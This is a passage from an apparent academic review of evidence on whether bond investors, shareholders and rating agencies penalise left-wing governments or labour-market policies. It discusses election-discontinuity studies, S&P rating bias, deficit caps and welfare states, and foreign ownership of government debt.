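It is also unclear why investors would wait. If they were sure at the time of a reform that the government's borrowing costs would be 141 basis points lower from year 5, the ten-year yield should fall by about 70 basis points immediately, since half of the bond's life lies beyond that point. By 2004, when the data on the 47 reforms begin, investors had seen nearly twenty years of the reforms that Ebeke studied. If yields reliably fell that much after these reforms, a fund manager could have made a lot of money by buying the bonds of every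 government that loosened its dismissal rules. Fund managers may be too worried about their next quarterly review to do this, but some investors have longer horizons.

Part of the gap may come from what the two studies measure. CDS prices reflect only default risk, while yields also include compensation for inflation. The average French CDS price was 47 basis points, so it could not have fallen by 70. In safe countries, a decline as large as the one Ebeke found would have to come mostly from lower inflation or other causes. The studies also cover different reforms. Investors could reasonably react to large cuts in job protection, the only reforms Ebeke studied, and still ignore the Malaysian rules on skills training that Mosley and colleagues included.

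The most likely interpretation is that reforms of job protection lower yields somewhat over several years, by much less than 141 basis points in safe countries, and that investors don't predict this well enough to react much at first. According to Ebeke, *Markets are Smart! Structural Reforms and Country Risk* (2016) found that indicators of labour markets, regulation and institutions help explain differences in CDS prices between countries. This doesn't settle the matter, because countries with better institutions also tend to have stronger public finances, and may pay less to borrow for that reason.

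Ebeke's regressions adjust for growth and the budget at the time of the reform but not for later changes in either. Adding growth, inflation and deficits over the following five years would show how much of the fall in yields they account for. If they accounted for all of it, a government that kept its strict dismissal rules but achieved the same growth, inflation and deficits by other means could expect to pay the same yield as one that relaxed them.

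## Whether investors and rating agencies judge who governs

Hardly any of the investors who discussed the subject with Mosley thought it mattered who governs. They could have cared which party was in office even if they ignored every labour law, because a change of government can alter dozens of policies at once. The most direct challenge to their view comes from Breen and colleagues, who compared 27 years of British news with daily movements in government bonds.

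### Political news and British bonds

The team sorted 3,901 paragraphs from the *Financial Times* by hand and used them as examples to train a classifier. This program then estimated how much of each day's British coverage from 1986 to 2012 belonged to each of three categories: political competition (the contest for power, such as polls, leadership challenges and party tactics), macroeconomic policy and microeconomic policy. The team left out the newspaper's section on companies and markets, because a report that bonds fell after a minister's speech would itself create a link between news and bonds.

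For bonds, they used the spread between ten-year British and American yields on 6,855 trading days. Changes in the average amount of coverage were not reliably associated with changes in the spread for any category. They then looked at surprises, the part of each day's change that the previous day's figures did not predict. Their main statistic is roughly the correlation between surprises in the news and surprises in the spread, adjusted for calm and turbulent periods. They interpret a positive value as a sign that the two are volatile together.

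| News about | Link with the spread | Link with the British yield alone | Average strength of the daily link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political competition | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| Macroeconomic policy | −0.022 | 0.012 | 0.045 |
| Microeconomic policy | −0.016 | −0.008 | 0.042 |

In the first two columns, only the figures for political competition are statistically reliable. Breen and colleagues conclude that investors judge politics daily and that rich democracies may have less freedom to set policy than Mosley thought.

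The link is weak, however. An ordinary correlation of 0.036 would account for about 0.1% of the daily variation in the spread. The true link may be somewhat stronger, since the classifier recognised only 71% of political paragraphs and such errors add noise to the measure. The evidence that politics matters more than macroeconomic policy is also less clear than it looks. With the British yield alone, the gap between the two is 0.020, about one standard error if the estimates are independent. A gap that small could easily arise by chance, although the gap in the first column is more convincing.

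The last column fits the conclusion less well, because all three kinds of news have almost the same average. None of the daily figures behind these averages is negative, even though two of the overall estimates are, so Breen and colleagues probably dropped the minus signs. If so, policy news was linked to bonds about as strongly as political news on a typical day, but the direction of the link changed more often and the effects cancelled out.

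The study's measure counts news without recording whether it is good or bad, so one would expect it to show no link between macroeconomic policy news and yields. News of a tight budget can fill as many columns as news of a reckless one while pushing yields in the opposite direction. De Jong scored each piece of Dutch budget news as good or bad and found a clear effect on the spread. The lack of a link is therefore weak evidence that British investors ignored macroeconomic policy. The figure for microeconomic policy has the same problem, and the coding rules also exclude social policy, education and energy from economic policy, so the study can't show how investors react to news about the welfare state.

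The link between political news and bonds rose by 0.025, or about two thirds of a standard deviation, in the month before an election. The largest increase came before the 2010 election, which produced a hung parliament. Budgets did not strengthen this link. According to the regression table, they slightly weakened the link between macroeconomic policy news and bonds, though the article's text describes an increase.

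Policy news mattered most when officials surprised investors. The link between macroeconomic policy news and bonds was 6.5% stronger than average after 19 Bank of England meetings with unexpected outcomes, and 1.8% weaker on the days of 107 meetings with expected ones. The link rose from about 0.05 to more than 0.2 after the Labour government unexpectedly gave the Bank control of interest rates in May 1997. A newly elected party made that decision, but it mainly affected inflation, which the investors in Mosley's study said they watched.

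Britain is also a favourable case for finding a link, as Breen and colleagues acknowledge. One party usually governs alone there, so an election or a leadership contest can change policy a good deal. The influence may run both ways, because a sharp fall in bond prices can start a leadership crisis, which then generates political news coverage.

Investors may also follow politics because they worry about repayment. McMenamin, Breen and Muñoz-Portillo (2020), in *Two-level games and market constraints on politics in Europe*, found that during the euro crisis markets watched national politics as a source of both national and European policy. Someone who held Greek bonds had good reason to follow German politics, since German votes helped decide whether Greece received more loans. Such an investor could follow a German election closely without having any opinion about German labour law.

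Breen and colleagues measured attention but did not record which party the news favoured, so their results are compatible with a penalty for the left, a penalty for the right, or general nervousness when nobody knows who will govern. To find a penalty, researchers have to compare how prices move when different parties win.

### Elections the left narrowly won or lost

This comparison is difficult because investors usually have a good idea who will win. In December 2021 Chile elected Gabriel Boric, a left-wing candidate, and share prices fell by more than 6%. *Chile's markets fell after people elected a leftist president*, an article by the economist Daniele Girardi on the website Almendron, works out what this implies if investors had given Boric a 60% chance. Take a price of 100 before the vote and 94 after it. The price before the vote was an average of the two possible outcomes, so

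100 = 0.6 × 94 + 0.4 × price if the right had won.

The missing price is 109, 16% above 94. The visible fall was therefore less than half of the result's effect.

Researchers rarely know the odds investors gave the left, but in a very close election those odds should be near 50%. If investors would charge 40 basis points more under the left, a narrow left win raises the yield by 20 basis points and a narrow loss lowers it by 20, a difference of 40. Comparing narrow wins with narrow losses is called a regression discontinuity design. It also helps separate the effect of a left victory from the effects of recessions and oil shocks, which influence both elections and prices, because countries where the left wins by a few seats should otherwise resemble those where it loses by a few.

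Girardi's *Partisan shocks and financial markets* (2018) applied this design to 929 national elections since 1945. On average across all elections, markets barely seemed to react to left-wing victories. But in close elections, a left-wing win lowered share prices by 13 to 15 percentage points between the month before and the month after the vote. The currency lost about 10 points against the dollar over three months. Yields on ten-year government bonds hardly moved.

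He also replaced the real election dates with random ones 500 times. Fewer than 3% of these runs produced a result for share prices as statistically strong as the real one, but more than half did for bond yields. The published version, *Partisan Shocks and Financial Markets* (2020), uses 758 elections and again finds a large fall in share prices and a mostly muted response in bonds.

The size of the fall depends partly on a correction. In parliamentary elections, a narrow left-wing majority raised the probability of a left-leaning government by only about 31 percentage points, since left-wing parties don't always govern together. Girardi therefore divides the raw reaction by 0.31, so a 5% fall becomes an effect of about 16%. This method is standard, but it magnifies any error in the raw figure. His estimates for 6 and 12 months after the election are too scattered to show whether the fall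 lasts.

In his slides on the published version, Girardi reports that the effect on shares was four times as large in developing countries as in rich ones. If the elections were split evenly between the two groups, an average fall of 13 points would mean a fall of about 5 points in rich countries and 21 in developing ones. The effect was also twice as large when the main left-wing party's programme was more interventionist than the median. Bond yields reacted little in any of these groups.

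Sattler (2013), in *Do markets punish left governments?*, found that the effect also depends on how freely the new government can act. In 205 elections since the 1950s, shares dropped considerably after left-wing victories and rose after right-wing ones in countries where the incoming government faced few political constraints, and the effect grew as investors learned more about who would be in the government. Elections had no effect on shares where constraints were strong. A government that needs the consent of coalition partners or a second chamber may be unable to carry out the programme investors dislike.

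According to Girardi, shares in Sattler's data fell by an average of 1.7 percentage points after a left victory. Sattler studied only elections in OECD countries, and investors had expected many of the results, which probably explains much of the gap between the two estimates.

*Political Orientation of Government and Stock Market Returns*, which covers 24 stock markets and 173 governments, finds no significant difference between stock returns under left-wing and right-wing governments. Investors could still expect left-wing governments to be bad for profits. Shares may drop once when investors learn that the left has won and then earn normal returns from the lower price, and a single drop of a few percent is hard to detect among several years of ordinary ups and downs.

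### What shareholders and bondholders stand to lose

A shareholder owns what is left of a firm's income after it has paid its workers, suppliers, lenders and taxes. Suppose profits make up 30% of national income, and a new government's labour laws and minimum wage are expected to shift three percentage points of national income from profits to workers. Profits would fall by 10%, and share prices should fall by roughly as much if investors expect the change to last. National income would be the same, and tax revenue might be too, so the government's bondholders would have lost nothing. Girardi similarly argues that a fall in Chilean share prices need not mean that investors expected the economy to shrink.

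Corporate tax divides the two groups even more sharply, because the revenue helps repay bondholders. Raising the rate from 25% to 30% cuts a firm's after-tax profit from 75 to 70 for every 100 it earns before tax, a drop of nearly 7%.

American evidence suggests that shareholders look closely at who gains from each party's policies. Amburgey (2025), in *How Election Shocks Move Markets*, measured surprises in presidential candidates' odds of winning. Apart from election results, the largest surprises came from events such as scandals and debates, which have little to do with the state of the economy. These surprises immediately moved share prices in the sectors that the two parties' platforms affect differently, which shows that these investors react to supply-side policy.

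Share and bond prices can move in opposite directions. Girardi describes a study by Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz of the 2004 American election, in which flawed exit polls changed the odds of a Bush victory for reasons unconnected with the economy. Investors associated a second term for George W. Bush with higher share prices and higher interest rates. Faster growth or larger deficits would explain both. A right-wing victory could therefore raise both share prices and the cost of new government borrowing.

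Shareholders also react to uncertainty itself. *Political Preferences and Stock Markets* examined 91 elections in EU countries and found that when changes in party support made the result less certain, they also made share prices more volatile before the vote.

A left-wing government may therefore face pressure from shareholders even if its bonds are unaffected. Lower share prices make it more expensive for firms to raise money and may discourage investment, though Girardi cites evidence that firms' investment depends much more on expected demand than on expected profits. This pressure differs from the kind Mosley studied, and a headline such as "markets fall after left-wing victory" can refer to shares alone.

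The muted reaction of bonds supports her claim, but it doesn't prove that bondholders are indifferent. Investors who sell shares may put some of the money into government bonds, which would hold yields down while fears of inflation pushed them up. Girardi suggests that reactions could also cancel because, if a new government spends more, an independent central bank may raise interest rates, while one under political control may have to cut them.

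In developing countries, he found that close left-wing victories had no reliable effect on bond yields, which is awkward for both sides of the debate. Investors there have more reason to worry about default, and Brazil's bonds fell sharply before the left won the 2002 election. The effect may vary too much between countries to show up in an average, or too few of these countries may have had a ten-year bond with recorded prices.

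### Bond yields where few parties compete

Ornstein, Hays and Franzese (2022), in *The interest premium for left government*, applied the same design to bonds alone, in parliamentary democracies from 1948 to 2015. They had interest rates for 335 elections, 135 of them close enough to be useful. A month after the election, yields were about 15 basis points higher when the largest left-wing party or alliance narrowly came first than when it narrowly came second. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 12 basis points to a rise of 41, so it includes both no effect and the 20 basis points Mosley found for all-left cabinets.

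Coming first in an election raised the left's chance of entering government by 58 percentage points where only a few parties had significant numbers of seats, but made almost no difference where there were many parties. Ornstein and colleagues therefore expected bonds to react only in the first group. They estimated a rise of 59 basis points there and a fall of 5 in the second group. The estimate for the first group came from 70 elections and its interval just includes zero, but it was larger when the two main parties were far apart ideologically. Sattler's result for shares follows a similar pattern, so investors seem to react to elections that can change policy.

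The government in the earlier example has debt of 100% of GDP and refinances one seventh of it each year. If it paid a premium of 59 basis points for a year, its annual interest would rise by about 0.08% of GDP until the bonds issued that year matured. Ornstein and colleagues estimate that the premium lasts about a year and peaks after ten months. Few left-wing governments would give up their programme to avoid that cost.

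The premium was largest between the early 1950s and the late 1970s, when capital controls made it hard to move money abroad. If investors threatened the left because capital was mobile, the premium should have grown as the controls disappeared. One explanation is that left-wing governments in many countries could still direct their central banks, and bondholders who expected them to tolerate higher inflation would have wanted a higher yield. Lasting inflation only 0.6 percentage points higher would justify an extra 59 basis points of yield.

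Ornstein and colleagues prefer a broader version of this argument. They suggest that governments had more control over spending and interest rates in those years, so it mattered more which party won. After capital became mobile, investors may have stopped charging left-wing governments higher interest because these governments no longer differed much from right-wing ones. If so, yields that don't rise under left-wing governments are poor evidence that governments are free to choose their policies, since a left-wing party that has dropped every policy investors disliked would also pay no premium.

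### What rating agencies penalise

Rating agencies grade governments on how likely they are to repay their debts. Their analysts start from economic figures but add judgements about other matters, such as political institutions. Rules on how much capital banks must hold use these ratings, so a bank may care about a government's grade even when it disagrees with the agency. If agencies assess more policies than investors do, ratings could widen the range of policies that markets constrain without investors noticing.

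Standard & Poor's (S&P), one of the three main agencies, comments on many policies. Barta and Makszin (2021), in *The politics of creditworthiness*, analysed the text of 635 S&P reports on 40 European countries from 1999 to 2012. They found that S&P scrutinised policy about equally across the countries, but paid less attention to politics in developed ones. The difference in attention to politics agrees with Mosley, who expected politics to matter less in safe countries. The similar scrutiny of policy does not fit her cost argument, which predicts that safe borrowers' policies should also attract less scrutiny. But an agency has different incentives from a fund manager, because it has to publish a report on every government it rates and needs material even for those whose default is almost unthinkable.

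Comments in a rating report may not affect the rating itself, so Barta and Johnston, in *Arbiters or Meddlers?*, combined the text of more than 600 S&P reports on European countries, from the same years, with party manifestos and economic data. Left-wing governments received lower ratings than their fiscal and economic figures would predict, as did governments that decided to maintain the size of the public sector or their welfare commitments. When the left was in power, S&P was also more likely to criticize day-to-day politics and to question whether the government would keep its promises or meet its forecasts.

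The period makes this finding hard to interpret. Socialist parties governed Greece, Portugal and Spain when the euro crisis began. If analysts knew that these countries' banks or public accounts were weaker than the official figures showed, they would have marked them down whoever was in office. In a regression that adjusted only for the official figures, the difference would then appear to be an effect of left-wing government. Two possible checks are to drop the crisis countries and to end the data in 2007.

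A research design used for corporate ratings would be more convincing. VoxEU's *Partisan professionals* compares analysts at different agencies who rate the same American firm in the same quarter, so the firm's finances can't explain differences between their ratings. It finds that the ratings depend partly on whether the analysts share the president's party. Such a bias favours the left in some years and the right in others. For governments, a researcher could compare the three agencies' ratings of one country at the same time, although each agency has only a few analysts per country and their politics may be hard to find out.

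Research on ratings has since moved from parties towards particular policies. In *Entitlements in the crosshairs*, Barta and Johnston (2019) use the agencies' official communications to argue that countries with large spending commitments get lower ratings. In *Rating Politics*, a summary of her book with Johnston on rich democracies, Barta (2024) goes further and describes agencies as central actors in global governance because they reward and penalise governments' political and policy choices.

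How much this constrains a government depends on whether a lower rating raises its yield. Investors have often repriced a government's bonds before an agency changes its grade, so a downgrade may give them little new information. The election studies also limit how large the effect can be. If left-wing governments regularly paid much more because of their ratings, investors should have anticipated it on election night, and bonds would have fallen along with shares. A smaller effect could have gone undetected. Governments also sometimes avoid policies that might lead to a downgrade, and they may do so even when it would not raise their borrowing costs, perhaps because the opposition would use it against them.

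### Whether party labels only predict deficits and inflation

A defender of Mosley's view can reply that investors and agencies use the party label only to forecast deficits and inflation. The studies described above adjust at most for economic figures at the time, but bondholders care about future figures.

For bonds, the reply is plausible because the partisan effects are so small. Peppel-Srebrny estimates from government forecasts that yields rise by 13 basis points for each percentage point of GDP in expected deficits. Investors would therefore demand a premium of 20 basis points if they expected deficits to be 1.5 points larger under the left. By Mosley's own estimate of 23 basis points per point of inflation, expecting an extra 0.9 points of inflation would be enough. Investors could easily have expected this in 1981, when several left-wing parties were promising large spending programmes.

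The forecast that left-wing governments would run looser fiscal policies would have been wrong in at least some later cases. *Left-wing austerity during international crises*, an article on the political science blog The Loop, reports that left-wing governments in advanced democracies ran tighter fiscal policies than right-wing ones during the crises of 1990–1994 and 2008–2013. An investor who used party labels to predict deficits in those years would have charged the wrong governments more to borrow. The article attributes the reversal to pressure from financial markets, so left-wing governments may have tightened their budgets because investors expected them not to. It also finds that investors worried only about deficits in the first crisis but about both deficits and spending in the second, which suggests that the constraint grew broader.

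The reply is slightly different for ratings. According to Ornstein and colleagues, a 2018 article by Barta and Johnston attributes the agencies' bias to the risk of having to downgrade a country during a government's term. Two governments might both have an expected deficit of 3% of GDP, but one is certain to run exactly that, while the other is equally likely to run 1% or 5%. If an agency would downgrade at 4%, only the second government is at risk. An agency that dislikes changing its ratings publicly may give that government a lower rating from the start. Bondholders have a similar reason to prefer the first government, since they lose a lot in a default and gain little from an unusually small deficit.

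In this version, agencies still care only about the deficit, but about its range as well as its average. The constraint would remain narrow, because a left-wing government could escape the penalty if it credibly committed to a 3% deficit, for example by letting an independent body enforce a fiscal rule.

The penalty for protecting welfare commitments is harder to explain this way. A country can have a large public sector and balance its budget if taxes are high enough. A rating agency might still worry that pensions and benefits will be difficult to cut in the next recession, which is again a worry about future deficits. But to remove it, the government would have to change the pensions, or at least make them adjust automatically when revenue falls. Holding down this year's deficit wouldn't be enough. The penalty therefore constrains the welfare state itself, even if the analyst who imposes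 it is thinking only about repayment.

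## What left and right governments did as capital became mobile

Bond market penalties limit a government only if it changes its policy to avoid them. If investors constrain rich democracies strongly but narrowly, left and right governments should have grown more alike in their deficits and inflation as capital controls fell, but stayed different in the size of the welfare state, the tax structure and the uses of public money. A broad constraint should have made them more alike in all of these areas. Budget records can be used to test these predictions, but they don't show why governments chose their policies.

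### Spending, taxes and public investment

Studies of partisan policy, meaning differences that depend on whether left or right parties govern, mostly use a regression in which the effect of party can vary with capital mobility:

policy = constant + *b* × left + *c* × mobility + *d* × left × mobility + … + remainder

The effect of a left government is then *b* + *d* × mobility. Suppose mobility runs from 0 to 4, *b* is 2% of GDP and *d* is −0.5. The left would spend 2% of GDP more than the right under capital controls, and the same as the right once markets were fully open. Convergence writers expected this kind of pattern, with *d* opposite in sign to *b*.

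In *Capital mobility, trade, and the domestic politics of economic policy* (1995), Garrett measured "left-labor power", which combines the political strength of left parties with the strength of trade unions. He found that as trade and capital mobility grew, left-labor power became more closely associated with fiscal expansion, but also with higher interest rates and lower taxes on companies.

This fits the narrow view less well than people often assume. Left governments kept a distinct fiscal policy, which investors are supposed to watch, and paid higher interest rates as a result, which some were willing to accept. They yielded on corporate tax, where Mosley's thesis allows governments wide latitude. That pressure more likely came from firms that can relocate than from bondholders, who gain from the revenue. Or there may have been no pressure, since a left government can tax companies lightly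 to encourage investment and tax their owners' incomes more heavily, much like the best policy in Przeworski and Wallerstein's model.

Swank found in *Global Capital, Political Institutions, and Policy Change in Developed Welfare States* (2002) that the effect of capital mobility on welfare states depended on political institutions, with no general tendency to shrink them. Welfare spending held up as markets opened in countries where unions and employers bargained nationally, elections were proportional and most citizens drew the same benefits. Capital mobility was associated with some welfare cuts where power was dispersed and benefits went mainly to the poor. An average over all rich countries would hide this difference because the effects in the two groups partly cancel out.

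Boix studied how parties in advanced economies tried to raise growth between 1960 and 1990. He found that left governments put more public money into infrastructure and education, while right governments relied more on lower taxes and private investment. He compared Spain under the Socialists with Britain under Margaret Thatcher in detail. The partisan difference is real, but it is weak evidence that markets leave governments free. If Peppel-Srebrny is right that borrowing to invest lowers yields, bondholders had no reason to punish the left's strategy.

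Spending totals can also mislead. Suppose 4% of workers are unemployed and the benefit is 70% of the average wage. Benefits then cost 2.8 average wages per 100 workers. If the government cuts the benefit to 60% and unemployment rises to 8%, the cost rises to 4.8. Spending on benefits has grown by more than two thirds, although each unemployed person gets less. Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme avoided this problem in 2003 by studying benefit levels in 18 countries from 1975 to 1995. They found that right-leaning governments made harsher cuts than left-leaning ones. Because capital became far more mobile over those years, their finding is better evidence than spending totals that partisan differences over welfare survived.

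Other researchers, including Helen Milner and Benjamin Judkins in 2004 and Nils Steiner and Christian Martin in 2012, found instead that economic openness narrowed the differences between left and right. Part of the disagreement comes from what each study measures. Milner and Judkins, for instance, studied what parties say about trade, on which a government may have little freedom after signing a trade agreement. A party can also move its programme towards its rival's and still protect sickness pay when it governs.

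### What the exchange rate leaves free

Most of these studies treat capital mobility as a single pressure on all economic policy. Clark and Hallerberg (2000), in *Mobile Capital, Domestic Institutions, and Electorally Induced Monetary and Fiscal Policy*, object that this ignores the standard economic result that mobile capital constrains monetary policy when the exchange rate is fixed and fiscal policy when it is flexible.

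Under a fixed exchange rate, a central bank that cuts interest rates drives money abroad. It then has to buy back its currency to stop it from falling, which pushes interest rates up again. If the government borrows and spends instead, interest rates start to rise and money flows in. The central bank has to create more currency to hold the exchange rate down, so interest rates stay low and the extra spending raises output.

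A flexible exchange rate reverses this. A cut in interest rates weakens the currency, which helps exporters and adds to the stimulus. But when the government borrows and spends, money flows in from abroad, the currency strengthens and exports fall. In the textbook extreme, extra public spending of 1% of GDP reduces net exports by the same amount, and output doesn't change.

A government that wants a boom before an election would be expected to use whichever policy tool works under its exchange rate regime. In data from OECD countries, Clark and Hallerberg found monetary expansions before elections only under flexible exchange rates. Thomas Oatley similarly found in 1999 that left and right governments still ran different macroeconomic policies after capital became mobile, and that the exchange rate regime determined which policies they could use.

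Many European governments tied their currencies to the German mark in the 1980s, which complicates any comparison of the periods with and without capital controls. Partisan differences in these governments' interest rates disappeared, but differences in their budgets may have grown, so a researcher's conclusion could depend on which of the two they examined.

The result is about whether a policy raises total output, not what the government pays to borrow. Under a flexible exchange rate, a left government that borrows to build nurseries still gets the nurseries, but the country exports less. The textbook constraint on fiscal policy is therefore rather weak for a party that cares more about what the economy produces than how much it produces.

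Clark later went further, arguing in *Capitalism, Not Globalism* that the mechanisms by which politicians control the economy have not changed since the war. He disagrees with both the convergence writers and their critics. If the main limits on governments come from private ownership of capital, as his title suggests, they existed before capital could cross borders, so a study comparing closed with open decades would miss them. This possibility is hard to dismiss because Ornstein and colleagues found that left governments paid their largest interest premium under capital controls.

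### Whether a cap on deficits also caps welfare

One objection to Mosley's thesis is that investors who limit the deficit may also limit welfare spending, even if they never think about it, because welfare is the largest item in most rich countries' budgets.

The budget identity answers part of this:

deficit = spending − revenue

A government that spends 35% of GDP and taxes 32% has the same 3% deficit as one that spends 55% and taxes 52%. If investors care only about the deficit, they should treat the two alike, although the second can fund a far larger welfare state. A cap on the deficit therefore restricts welfare spending only where the government can't raise taxes or cut other spending.

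A government may be unable to raise more tax revenue because voters refuse to pay more, or because a coalition partner has promised them that they won't have to. Mobile capital can also shrink the tax base. Suppose a country has taxable profits of 12% of GDP and a corporate tax rate of 25%, which raises 3% of GDP. If it increases the rate to 30% and profits stay put, it collects 3.6%. If companies move enough profit abroad to reduce the base to 10% of GDP, it still collects only 3%. Under a deficit cap, the government would then have to fund new nurseries by raising other taxes or cutting other programmes.

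In this case two narrow pressures combine into a broader one. Bondholders insist on limiting the deficit, and companies avoid corporate tax. Neither group cares about the other's concern or objects to nurseries. The government can still pay for nurseries by taxing wages or consumption, roughly as the large Nordic welfare states do, but the nurseries then redistribute less from owners to workers. Garrett's findings on corporate tax suggest that something like this happened, so the size of the welfare state may be a poor guide to how much a left government redistributed.

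Under a deficit cap, higher interest payments leave slightly less room for other spending. If higher yields cost a government an extra 0.5% of GDP a year and investors already hold it to a deficit of 3%, it has to cut programmes or raise taxes to cover a sum it could otherwise have borrowed.

Recessions also make the same cap harder for a large state to meet. If GDP falls by 4%, revenue falls in line with it, and public spending stays the same in money terms, the deficit rises more as a share of GDP in a country where public spending is a larger share of GDP.

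| | Smaller state | Larger state |
|---|---|---|
| Spending before the recession | 35% of GDP | 55% of GDP |
| Revenue before the recession | 32% | 52% |
| Deficit before the recession | 3% | 3% |
| Deficit after GDP falls by 4% | 4.5% | 5.3% |
| Cuts or tax rises needed to return to 3% | 1.5% | 2.3% |

The larger state has to find 50% more money, and more still if unemployment benefits push up its spending. Investors who look past the recession would not ask for this. Peppel-Srebrny's regressions suggest that investors mind lasting deficits much more than a deficit in one bad year. But if investors or a treaty enforce the same deficit limit every year, governments with large welfare states face larger cuts in each recession, even though the limit isn't specific to welfare.

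### Why a weak correlation doesn't settle it

Mosley checked whether the headline indicators closely tracked more detailed policies. If governments with small deficits and low inflation nearly always had small welfare states too, investors who rewarded low deficits and inflation would in effect be rewarding small welfare states. She found no correlation above 0.46 between any headline measure and any detailed one, so a single headline measure accounts for at most about a fifth of the variation in any one detailed policy (0.46² ≈ 0.21). Governments with similar deficits had quite different budgets.

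This is useful evidence that many combinations exist, but weak evidence about what any one government could do. Ten countries could all run deficits of 3% of GDP while their spending ranged from 35% to 55% of GDP, so deficits and welfare would be unrelated across the group. But if none could raise taxes, each would still have to cut a pound of spending for every pound it took off its deficit.

A further problem is that an item can help determine a total yet correlate only moderately with it. If a deficit is the sum of five items that vary independently and by similar amounts, each item has a correlation of 1/√5, or 0.45, with the deficit, even though the five together determine it completely. A maximum of 0.46 is thus about what one would expect if every item mattered and none dominated.

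A very strong constraint could also lower the correlation. If markets forced every government to run a deficit of almost exactly 3%, the remaining differences would come mostly from accidents of timing and accounting and would correlate with little. The lowest correlations, which seem the most reassuring, would then appear where investors had the most power over the budget.

A better test would track how left and right governments reduced their deficits when they had to. The deficit cap left them a real choice if left governments mostly raised taxes and right governments mostly cut spending, but not if both cut benefits by similar amounts, whatever the correlation across countries.

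### Policies that nobody proposes

Suppose a left party wants to raise welfare spending by 5% of GDP but expects investors to tolerate only 2%. It proposes 2%, wins and carries out the plan, while its right-wing rival would have added nothing. A researcher would see a clear partisan difference and no rise in yields, even though investors had prevented three fifths of the increase the party wanted. Studying more countries wouldn't reveal this, because budgets don't include spending that parties wanted but never proposed.

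Convergence is just as ambiguous. If the gap between left and right shrinks from 5% of GDP to 2%, investors may be the cause, but the left may also have changed its mind about what public spending achieves, or voters may have become less willing to pay taxes. Treaties can also cause convergence. A formal letter from the European Commission is usually enough to bring a government into line with EU law, and the Maastricht limits applied to every country that wanted to join the euro. Comparisons with countries such as Australia and Canada help a little, because they were exposed to market pressure but not bound by the treaty.

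Politicians often say that markets leave them no choice. David Cameron in Britain and Nicolas Sarkozy in France both justified budget cuts this way. Erskine Bowles, who co-chaired President Obama's commission on the debt, warned that Asian lenders might stop buying American bonds while American yields were falling to historic lows. His worry may have been sincere, and even a mistaken worry constrains a government that acts on it. But a politician who wants to cut spending anyway has a reason to blame bondholders.

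Campaign promises can reveal some intentions that don't appear in budgets. If a party promises a benefit and drops it after the election, the researcher still has to find out what stopped it. A treaty may have made the benefit illegal, investors or employers may have threatened to leave, voters may have lost interest, or a recession may have used up the money. These explanations can overlap, since investors often start to worry about the deficit when an unexpected recession hits.

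A party can keep every promise and still be tightly constrained by financial markets, because it may promise only what it expects them to tolerate. For example, a party might promise ten costly measures and deliver six, then promise only six at the next election and deliver five. Its rate of kept promises would rise from 60% to 83% even though it did less. It could also promise "a fairer tax system", which is hard to break because it commits the party to almost nothing. To detect this anticipation, researchers need to measure how far apart the parties' programmes are and how vague they have become, as well as how many promises each party kept.

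### Governments with foreign creditors

Rommerskirchen (2019), in *Foreign bond investors and market discipline*, studied whether it matters who owns government bonds, both for how investors price the debt and for how governments respond. In advanced economies, the share of government bonds held by foreigners rose from 8% in 1979 to 45% in 2009. Foreign investors are generally expected to sell more readily than domestic banks and pension funds, which governments can influence through regulation or informal pressure. One account of Belgium in the 1980s attributes the government's ability to keep financing its deficits cheaply largely to its captive domestic lenders.

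Her data cover 12 advanced economies from 1981 to 2008. She estimated two equations together, because spreads affect budgets and budgets affect spreads. Leaving out the other variables, they are

- spread = (*m* + *n* × foreign share) × debt + …
- consolidation = (*p* + *q* × foreign share) × spread + …

She measured spreads against American yields. Consolidation means deliberate tax rises and spending cuts, measured as a percentage of GDP, so it excludes budget improvements caused by a boom.

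Rommerskirchen found that a higher spread led governments to consolidate more once foreigners held at least 10% of the debt, and that this effect doubled as the foreign share went from 20% to 60%. The study found no evidence that foreign ownership changed how spreads respond to debt.

The equation is linear, so if the effect doubles between 20% and 60%, it is proportional to the foreign share plus 20 percentage points. At the 2009 average of 45%, a given spread would produce about 2.3 times as much consolidation as at the 1979 average of 8%. With no foreign holders, the estimated effect would still be half as large as at 20%. The 10% threshold therefore marks where the estimate becomes statistically reliable, and governments below it may also respond.

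Governments thus seem to have feared foreign bondholders more than prices justified. Finance ministers may misjudge what investors want, and Rommerskirchen thinks the gap supports accounts in which governments try to please investors whose preferences they don't know well. But ministers could also be right to worry. All holders of a bond face the same market price, and a domestic fund that expects foreigners to sell will sell too, so spreads in ordinary times might not depend on who owns the debt. The danger from foreign owners may be a sudden stop in lending, which none of the 12 governments experienced in those years. Standard & Poor's treated a foreign share above 60% as bad for a government's creditworthiness.

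Causation could also run from risk to ownership. In Greece the foreign share fell from 75% in late 2008 to 42% in late 2015, while domestic banks' share more than doubled. Rommerskirchen tried to rule this out by predicting foreign ownership from how difficult a country's language is for English speakers. This method sorts the 12 countries into only four groups, with Germany and Japan each alone in one, and Japan differs from Ireland in many ways besides language. The language groups also never change, so they can't explain why foreign ownership rose.

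The Maastricht Treaty is a more serious rival explanation. Seven of the 12 countries joined the euro in 1999 and had to reduce their deficits beforehand. Italy and Spain entered the 1990s with high yields and were selling more of their debt abroad. If they had tightened their budgets only to qualify for the euro, the regression could still have attributed the cuts to foreign investors. The result holds when the data start in 1990, but the treaty mattered most in those years. Dropping the seven countries would be a better check, though it would leave only five.

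Anticipation biases the estimate in the opposite direction. A government that cuts its deficit early enough to keep its spread from rising appears in the data to have done so without market pressure. The most cautious governments would therefore weaken the measured link between spreads and budgets.

She also found that governments consolidated less in election years, but that the ideology of the governing parties made no reliable difference. Korpi and Palme found that right-leaning governments cut benefits more harshly. If both findings about parties hold, left and right may have reduced deficits by similar amounts but by different means, which would fit the narrow view well. This evidence is only suggestive, because her measure combines tax rises and spending cuts, and other studies have found partisan differences in consolidation. The underlying dataset records both taxes and spending,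 so researchers could separate them and test directly whether foreign ownership pushes left governments towards spending cuts.

Governments with more short-term debt also consolidated more, probably because they had to return to investors sooner. Governments partly choose both the maturity of their debt and who owns it. Some abolished taxes on the interest they paid to foreigners, and in 2005 Germany replaced a German-only auction system with a website that bidders abroad could use. These measures were meant to lower borrowing costs, but if Rommerskirchen is right, they also made governments quicker to cut when spreads rose.

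### Which welfare states opened their borders to capital

Governments had to lift controls for capital to become mobile, though studies of partisan policy usually treat mobility as something that happened to them. Governments with certain kinds of welfare state may have been more willing to lift controls. *The Political Economy of Capital Account Liberalization*, by Brune, Guisinger and colleagues, covered 173 countries from 1973 to 1999 and found that in developed countries, high government spending and open capital markets went together. This contradicts the simplest version of convergence, in which openness goes with small government. But it doesn't show that openness had no effect on the welfare state, since a government might have opened its markets only because a large welfare state already protected its citizens from the consequences.

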